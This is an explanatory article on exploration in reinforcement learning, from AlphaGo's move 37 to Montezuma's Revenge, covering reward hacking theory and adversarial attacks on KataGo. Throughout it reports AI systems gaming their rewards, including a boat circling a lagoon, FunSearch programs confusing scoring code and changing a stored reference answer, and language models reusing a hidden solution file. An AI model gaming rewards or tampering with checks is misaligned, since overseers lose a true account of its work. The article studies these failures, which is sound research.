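# Exploration in reinforcement learning as a source of new strategies and unsafe behavior

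## How an agent searches by trial and error, and what the search can find

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot body or a set of programming tasks. It receives a numerical score for the result, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Engineers have used the method to beat champions at Go, to control plasma in a fusion reactor and to teach language models mathematics and coding.

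An agent that only repeated its best action so far would never find a better one. It also has to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best to learn what they lead to. Exploration produces new strategies and also some odd failures. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unlike human play that some onlookers suspected an operator's error, and AlphaGo won the game. In the same year researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where its boat could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

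*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) retells both stories in a collection of 26 such surprises from the work of more than 100 researchers. The practical problem is how to keep useful strategies like the Go move while eliminating unwanted behavior like that in the lagoon, preferably before training ends.

### Policy, reward, episode and update

Suppose a robot is learning to clean a floor by trial and error. It chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. When the floor is dirty, the robot usually wanders about, sometimes sweeps, and rarely drapes a cloth over its own camera. One run of the job from start to finish is called an episode. At the end of each episode, the camera photographs the floor, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if the picture shows no dirt and 0 if it does.

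The robot learns when the training program updates its policy. Suppose it runs four episodes and earns 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. In policy-gradient methods, a common family, the program compares each episode's reward with that average. It then adjusts the network so that the actions in the two above-average episodes become more probable and the actions in the two below-average episodes become less probable. The robot runs a new batch of episodes with the updated policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) states the general aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually written J.

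*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models fit the same scheme. The model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a complete response is an episode. The reward typically arrives only at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer or runs the model's code against tests.

### Ways of widening the search

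Designers can make an agent try a broader or narrower range of behavior, and the simplest way to broaden it is to have the agent sometimes act at random. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains a rule called epsilon-greedy, under which an agent might take its best-looking action 90 percent of the time and a random other action the remaining 10 percent. This works for improvements one step away, but it almost never produces a long run of unusual steps. With four alternatives at each point, the chance of one particular sequence of ten such steps is 0.025 to the tenth power, or about one in ten quadrillion. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes less wasteful rules. Boltzmann exploration tries actions with higher estimated value more often, and upper-confidence methods favor actions that could still turn out to be good.

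Another approach rewards the policy for being unpredictable. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and adding an entropy bonus to the reward keeps the policy from settling on a few actions too soon. The bonus can also pull training away from its original objective, so designers often reduce it as training goes on. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bonus has negligible or even harmful effects in language models, because a model chooses from a huge vocabulary over a long response and the extra probability goes to tokens that make no sense. The paper proposes encouraging variety only among tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

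A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely or never seen. Researchers have adapted the idea to language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists versions that score an answer by how much its meaning differs from that of other answers, as well as a method that gives extra weight to correct answers the model was unlikely to produce.

Designers can also increase the amount of search. They can sample many attempts at the same task, or let the agent simulate possible continuations before it acts, as Go programs do with Monte Carlo tree search. They can also train a population of agents together, so that each faces opponents that play differently. Murphy's example of population training is AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft.

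### Why one search finds both inventions and exploits

A short calculation shows what all this breadth buys. Let p be the probability that a single attempt contains some particular behavior, and let N be the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that the behavior never appears is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

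A training run of 100 updates with 256 attempts each has 25,600 attempts in total. A behavior with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt has about a 92 percent chance of occurring at least once in that run. A behavior with a probability of one in a million has about a 2.5 percent chance, and would need about 693,000 attempts to have a 50 percent chance. The methods above work by increasing the number of attempts or by raising the probability of behavior that the agent would otherwise almost never try.

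The formula is the same for good and bad behavior. The p can be the probability of an original move in Go or of putting the cloth over the camera. A designer who narrows the whole search makes both less likely.

The update then makes rewarded behavior more likely. Suppose only one attempt in a batch of 256 earns the reward of 1. The average reward is 1/256, so that attempt scores 0.996 above average and is strongly reinforced. If 90 percent of attempts already succeed by sweeping as intended, an attempt that covers the camera scores only 0.1 above average, the same as one that sweeps. Under this simple comparison, a rare trick is reinforced most when the intended task is hardest.

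Experiments with language models show a similar pattern, though without any updates to the network. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and logged every use of them. In puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, most models used the loopholes more often as the puzzles got harder. The group also had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. Two never used the hidden file. The others often needed several games to find it, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Their memory of past games played the role that network updates play in training.

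More attempts alone do not necessarily lead to more cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that sample several candidate actions at each turn and let another model pick one. A judge model labeled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and no sampling setting differed significantly from its baseline. But those agents had finished training, so shortcuts that happened to work were not reinforced, and the selector rated apparent progress instead of the final score.

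### When a higher score means a worse result

The robot's designers have a clean floor as their intended goal. They train the robot on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for that goal and is based on whether a photograph shows dirt. An exploit is behavior that raises the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. Other writers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, one for the proxy and one for the true goal, and a set of policies the agent might follow. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

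J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. This reversal makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a reversal, so leaving something out of the proxy is sometimes safe.

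That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though it does about half the work. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may randomize, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same expected value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, and small shifts in those frequencies will expose any real difference in the weights. The result still holds for policies that are nearly deterministic and for policies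 that are nearly optimal on the proxy. It also applies to exploring agents, since they randomize by design.

The theorem shows that a reversal exists somewhere among the possible policies, but training may never reach it, so the result is weaker in practice than it sounds. The theorem also covers harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable.

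Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, applied the definition to training language models on automatically checked tasks. If the checker accepts a share a of all answers, a share h of those accepted answers are wrong, and the checker never rejects a correct answer, then the share of correct answers is a(1 − h). Training pushes a up regardless of h. If acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10 to 30 percent, reward goes up but correctness falls from 45 to 42 percent.

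Whether training makes answers more or less correct can depend on how common the exploit is at the start. In a simple simulated problem, Moya and colleagues saw correctness improve when 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the outset. At 30 percent it improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined throughout. They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. By the end of training, 99.4 percent of the model's answers were accepted and 2.2 percent were correct. The setup was designed to produce this failure, since the model had already seen examples of the exploit, but it shows how far the acceptance rate and correctness can diverge.

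Moya and colleagues also proved that an exploit cannot be detected from the training record alone if the checker is the only source of information about correctness. Even with every answer, every score and the network's parameters, no one could tell whether accepted answers were wrong, because the record would be identical if they were all right. The proof does not rule out detection by a monitor that can judge answers on its own, since such a monitor adds information that the checker lacks. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers for true correctness and used the results to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2 percent correct.

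### Harm done while trying

An agent can learn a harmful exploit, but its exploration can also do damage before it has learned anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two problems using the example of a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes, which is a fault in the objective. Even with a good objective, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop, which is unsafe exploration. A large penalty for doing so would come only after the accident.

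A single appearance of an exploit matters because the update may turn it into a habit, but a dangerous act does harm as soon as the agent tries it. If the chance of the act is one in 10,000 per attempt, the agent will perform it two or three times on average in 25,600 attempts, even if training later eliminates the behavior. The wet mop does no harm in a simulator, but an exploit learned there can remain in the finished policy when it is used in the real world.

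Amodei and colleagues noted that common exploration rules do not account for danger. Epsilon-greedy explores by picking actions at random, and other rules treat any untried action as promising. An agent that explores more purposefully could do more harm, since it can follow a bad plan for many steps, while random actions would stray from it. Engineers often program in safeguards, such as making a robot helicopter override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers can anticipate everything that might go wrong, which gets harder as agents take on more open-ended work.

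### Same process, or faulty specification?

*AI Finds A Way* argues from its 26 cases that invention and exploitation come from the same process, and that optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole." Its best evidence comes from projects that produced both. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, had a language model write small programs and kept the ones that an automatic evaluator scored highly. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line, and helped researchers make the biggest improvement in 20 years to a known bound. Its programs also returned values of the wrong type to confuse the scoring code, and in at least one case found the reference answer in the computer's memory and changed it. FunSearch evolves programs instead of training a policy, but like reinforcement learning,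 it selects by score.

A controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnets, is harder to classify. It kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because the mechanical strain might break the machine.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. In their main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. By "specification" they mean the training environment and its hidden assumptions as well as the reward. In their account, the same ingenuity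 that gives a move like AlphaGo's when the specification is right gives a flipped block when it is wrong. They also concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

The two accounts overlap (Krakovna is an author of both) and disagree mainly about how to prevent exploits. Anyone can redescribe an exploit afterward as a gap in the specification, so evidence can count against the specification account only if it makes a prediction. The natural prediction is that repairing the task stops the exploit and preserves the inventions. The tokamak case fits, since the team took the auxiliary coils away from the agent, retrained it, and got a controller that worked without the strain. *AI Finds A Way* expects such repairs to fall behind as agents get better at finding gaps, and suggests that holding an agent strictly to any fixed objective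 may also prevent discoveries. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues lends some support to the view that repairs will fall behind, since almost no proxy is safe under unlimited search. They concluded that designers must restrict the policies an agent can reach, limit how hard it optimizes, or stop relying on reward alone.

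## AlphaGo: a move that human players would almost never choose

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four of them.

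Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it toward the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who watched from London, told Dharna and colleagues that the people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo still played it because its model of human play only guided which moves it examined first.

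### How AlphaGo weighs a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks and more training but worked in much the same way.

The team first trained a policy network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. This network predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Finally, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, on 30 million positions that each came from a different self-play game.

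During a match, AlphaGo simulates many continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(a) is the move's prior probability from the human-imitating network. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N_total is the number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c, which the team set to 5, controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that grows with the prior probability and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

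The copy of the policy network trained by self-play won more than 80 percent of its games against the original, which imitated human players. Yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when the human-imitating network guided its search. Silver and colleagues presume that imitating people made the search broader, because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

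### How a one-in-10,000 move wins the search

Suppose the search is choosing between two moves. Move A is conventional, with a prior of 0.4 and an average result of 0.10, or a 55 percent chance of winning. Move B has a prior of 0.0001 and a true average result of 0.30, or a 65 percent chance of winning, but its Q is 0 until the search tries it. The table applies the formula with c = 5, ignoring all other moves and the refinements of the real program.

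| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Score of A | Visits to B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.298 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 48,000 | 48,000 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 48,001 | 48,000 | 0.109 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 96,001 | 48,000 | 0.113 | 48,001 | 0.300 |

For almost 48,000 simulations the search examines only A, while A's bonus shrinks and B's slowly grows. Then the search tries B once. The result is good, so the search keeps returning to B. B's bonus soon disappears, but by then its average result keeps it ahead. After another 48,000 simulations B has the most visits, and the program plays it. If the first tries had gone badly, B's score would have dropped below A's and the search would have gone back to A.

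The outcome depends heavily on the starting numbers. If A's average result were 0.5, B would get its first try only after about a million simulations, so the search turns to unlikely moves mainly when the usual ones give poor results. If B's prior were one in a million, its first try would come after about 400 million simulations. The human prior never rules out a move completely, but it can delay the first try until after the available thinking time has run out.

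Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was also unlikely. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of it being played at one in 10,000, and it led to his only win of the match.

### AlphaGo Zero: finding human openings, then dropping them

AlphaGo's search found move 37 during a game, after training had ended. In AlphaGo Zero, search became part of training, so a discovery in one game could change how the program played later ones. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave this program the rules but no human games. Its single network, which outputs move probabilities and predicts the winner, started with random weights.

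The program played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The network then learned to predict each move's share of the search visits and the winner of the game. In the example above, the search gave B half of its visits, so training would push the network's probability for B from 0.0001 toward 0.5. Later searches in similar positions would then explore B from the start.

With no human prior to supply variety, the team added randomness in two places. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves in proportion to their visits instead of always taking the most visited. It also mixed noise into the prior probabilities of the position it was about to play from, which is the root of the search tree:

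P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a).

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and the η(a) are random numbers that add up to 1 over all moves. The team drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.03, which puts most of the noise on a different handful of moves each time. If a tenth of the noise lands on a move with a network probability of 0.0001, the move's prior rises to about 0.025, or 250 times as high. The noise affects only which moves the search examines; a bad move will still produce bad results, so the search will stop examining it.

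After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. During training it rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players have refined over centuries. The paper records when five of them first appeared. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a common human one, an invasion at the 3-3 point, but it later switched to a variation that people had not known. A comparison network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training.

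### What human players learned

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, says in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for AI's influence on human play in more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They evaluated each move with KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any human. KataGo estimated how many percentage points lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's best move. A move's quality score is 100 minus that difference.

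To measure novelty, the researchers found the point in each game where the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the database. This point should come later as the database grows. But after AlphaGo, players began to leave known sequences earlier.

Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Before AlphaGo, the move that first made a game different from earlier ones was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

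Memorizing the programs' moves does not seem to fully explain the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game is already unique. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical record, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new, hardly changed the novelty trend.

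Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes evidence from a natural experiment that access to the programs mattered. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who could not use the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The effect on openings was smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves, followed by a decline in their diversity. The analysis centers on the first two moves, so players may have agreed more on how to begin but diverged sooner afterward. Human play had also begun to change before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the undecided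 parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games, this measure started to rise after 2008, when weaker tree-search programs were already available. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level.

Poker players also learned from a program, Libratus, which beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, says overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

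### Why the new moves did no harm

AlphaGo searched widely and without regard for convention, but it did not go wrong the way the CoastRunners program did. One reason is that the rules of Go define winning completely, so AlphaGo's designers could reward winning itself instead of a stand-in such as the boat's points. The rules also limit the program to placing a stone on a legal point or passing.

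Mistakes also did no harm beyond using computing time, though one side lost in each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games. But self-play becomes less orderly, even in simulation, once the game includes physical objects that agents can push around.

Finally, a program can score a finished game of Go exactly, so no one has to decide whether a strange move looks right. The search can explore the positions that follow the move, and self-play can test the resulting judgments in games with a definite winner. A language model's answer can seldom be checked as reliably.

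Under this explanation, more training in Go should produce better play and no exploits, but the programs that later beat KataGo are an exception.

### The programs that beat KataGo

KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested how close KataGo had come to such a strategy by training other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it.

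An adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. When the adversary's tree search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The researchers started the adversary from random weights, partly so that it would explore for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong player. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

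The first adversary trained with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally treat the scattered stones as dead. But the games used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were made for computers and which KataGo had trained with. Under these rules, territory containing those stones did not count for KataGo, so it lost.

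The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it learned a different attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

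This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of games. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo.

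Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games, learned to perform the attack unaided, and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Strategy or exploit?

Every move in these games was legal, and the adversary won under the agreed rules. Exploiting an opponent's weakness is also ordinary competitive play. Libratus's overbets, for example, worked partly because they put people in situations they handled badly. The cyclic attack is a successful strategy if the aim is to beat KataGo, as it was for Wang and colleagues.

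The same legal wins would be an exploit if the designer wanted a strong Go player. In that case, the win rate against KataGo is the proxy reward, and strength against players in general is the true reward. The adversary wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo, while a copy of KataGo would win about half. But the adversary loses to amateurs, and KataGo beats professionals. The adversary therefore scores higher than KataGo on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward. This is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define hackability.

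Wang and colleagues use a similar test to distinguish an attack from better play. They look for a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary. The test distinguishes the attack from the inventions of AlphaGo Zero, which beat all its predecessors, and from move 37, which players have since accepted as a reasonable idea. However, it requires a varied set of opponents, which KataGo's own training did not include.

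The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but not which opponents a good player should be able to beat. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so success against those copies serves as a proxy for success against everyone. KataGo's rising strength during training did not reveal the gap between the two. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until they trained an opponent to look for it.

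### Later defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Against one of the resulting networks, the original adversary won none of 50 games. After further training, it used a slightly different version of the attack and won 47 percent of games against the same network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

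In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first was this same defense after KataGo had practiced for longer. In the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the blind spot. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

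| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent result came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because the rule against repeating a position forbids it. The other four results came from variants of the cyclic attack. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained against one could still lose to another.

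The defenses did make attacks require more compute. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore eventually remove the vulnerability.

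Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, the researchers suspect that self-play causes it. An agent that plays only against a copy of itself may have little reason to explore, and can settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails when the stones form a ring. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would expose the agent to strategies it would not try against itself.

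## Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack: paying an agent to seek novelty

Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so even a beginner program gets a result to learn from. Many other tasks give no reward until the agent has completed a long series of correct actions. For years researchers studied this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. Their main remedy was the novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents trained with it reached rooms that earlier programs had never reached, but they also developed some strange and risky habits.

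### Why random actions fail

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to earn the first points. The player climbs down a ladder, jumps onto a pole and then onto a raised platform, climbs down another ladder, jumps to avoid an enemy, and climbs a last ladder to a key. Nothing along the way earns points, so the agent can't tell from the score that it is getting closer. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program that explored with the epsilon-greedy rule, still scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

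*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting entirely at random picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Some later programs reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. But many of the game's rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and random actions almost never cover that distance.

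A simple novelty bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a situation. For example, a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting visits fails when the agent sees the game as pixels, because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail. Researchers therefore estimated counts from how often the agent had seen similar screens. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with such a bonus had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent without it had visited two.

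### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues replaced the counts with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it converts each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has visited and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus for reaching a screen s is the predictor's squared error,

i(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

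where f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. A network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. The bonus is therefore large in an unfamiliar room and shrinks as the agent returns to it. The researchers checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

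During training, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the game reward e and the bonus i:

r = 2e + i.

Burda and colleagues limited each game reward to between −1 and 1 and rescaled the bonus to keep its size steady. The agent's estimate of future game reward stops at "game over," while its estimate of future bonuses continues into the next game. They compare this to a player attempting a tricky jump toward a suspected secret room. Failure only means replaying the start of the game, so a curious player accepts the risk. They stopped the game reward estimate at "game over" because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

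The agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. Even agents that received no game reward consistently found more than half the rooms, since picking up keys and opening doors leads to new screens.

The bonus did not produce long-term plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and two doors block the way to the final room. To reach that room, the agent must leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn an immediate reward. It rarely did this. In Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, it found no positive reward at all.

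### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) proposed two reasons why novelty bonuses fall short. The first is detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the west maze before wandering into the east one. By the time it finishes the east maze, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the west maze. It has also used up the bonuses along the way there, so it has no incentive to return. The second is derailment, which happens because agents add random actions throughout each game. If reaching a distant room takes hundreds of precise moves, those random actions usually kill the agent or lead it astray before it arrives.

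Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive. It shrinks each screen to a grayscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at this size as one place, or cell. For each cell, it stores the best route found so far and a saved copy of the game. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favoring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
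2. Restore the saved game at that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace old routes with better ones.

This phase uses no neural network and produces only fixed sequences of moves, which fail if the game's timing changes slightly. A second phase trains a policy to cope with such changes. It starts the agent near the end of a successful route and moves the starting point back each time the agent matches the route's score. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reported a later version's scores, which the table compares with the earlier results.

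| Player | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithm without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific knowledge | 1,731,645 |

The last version identified cells by the agent's position, room, level and keys instead of the shrunken screen. Its average score exceeded the human record of 1.2 million. The comparison with random network distillation is not entirely fair, because Burda's agent faced random disturbances throughout training and could not restore saved games.

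Go-Explore uses novelty to decide where to search, not as a reward, but it still found an exploit in Montezuma's Revenge. The last room of each level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. A little-known bug, the "treasure room curse," lets a player who makes a certain sequence of moves stay indefinitely while new gems keep appearing. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring route used the bug. Go-Explore searches first and trains a network afterward, so Ecoffet and colleagues were able to remove these routes before any network learned the exploit, but they had to recognize it first.

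Recent work combines the two methods. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue that training a policy to chase a constantly changing bonus wastes effort. Their program runs a group of game copies side by side, each acting at random for a few steps. It picks the surviving copy with the most reward, breaking ties by the prediction error from random network distillation, and restarts dead copies from the chosen copy's position. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes, as in Go-Explore. The method achieved the best results so far without game-specific knowledge on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture, with about a tenth as much play as methods that train on a bonus. *TopoExplore* (2026) extends Go-Explore, keeping its archive and adding one term to the formula for choosing cells.

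These searches can restore the game after the agent dies, so a death does little harm and shows that a route fails. A physical robot usually can't go back to the moment before an accident.

### When danger earns a bonus

After Burda's agent collected all the game reward it could reliably get, it often began interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor still makes large errors on them. In one recorded game, the bonus rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and also when it lost a life.

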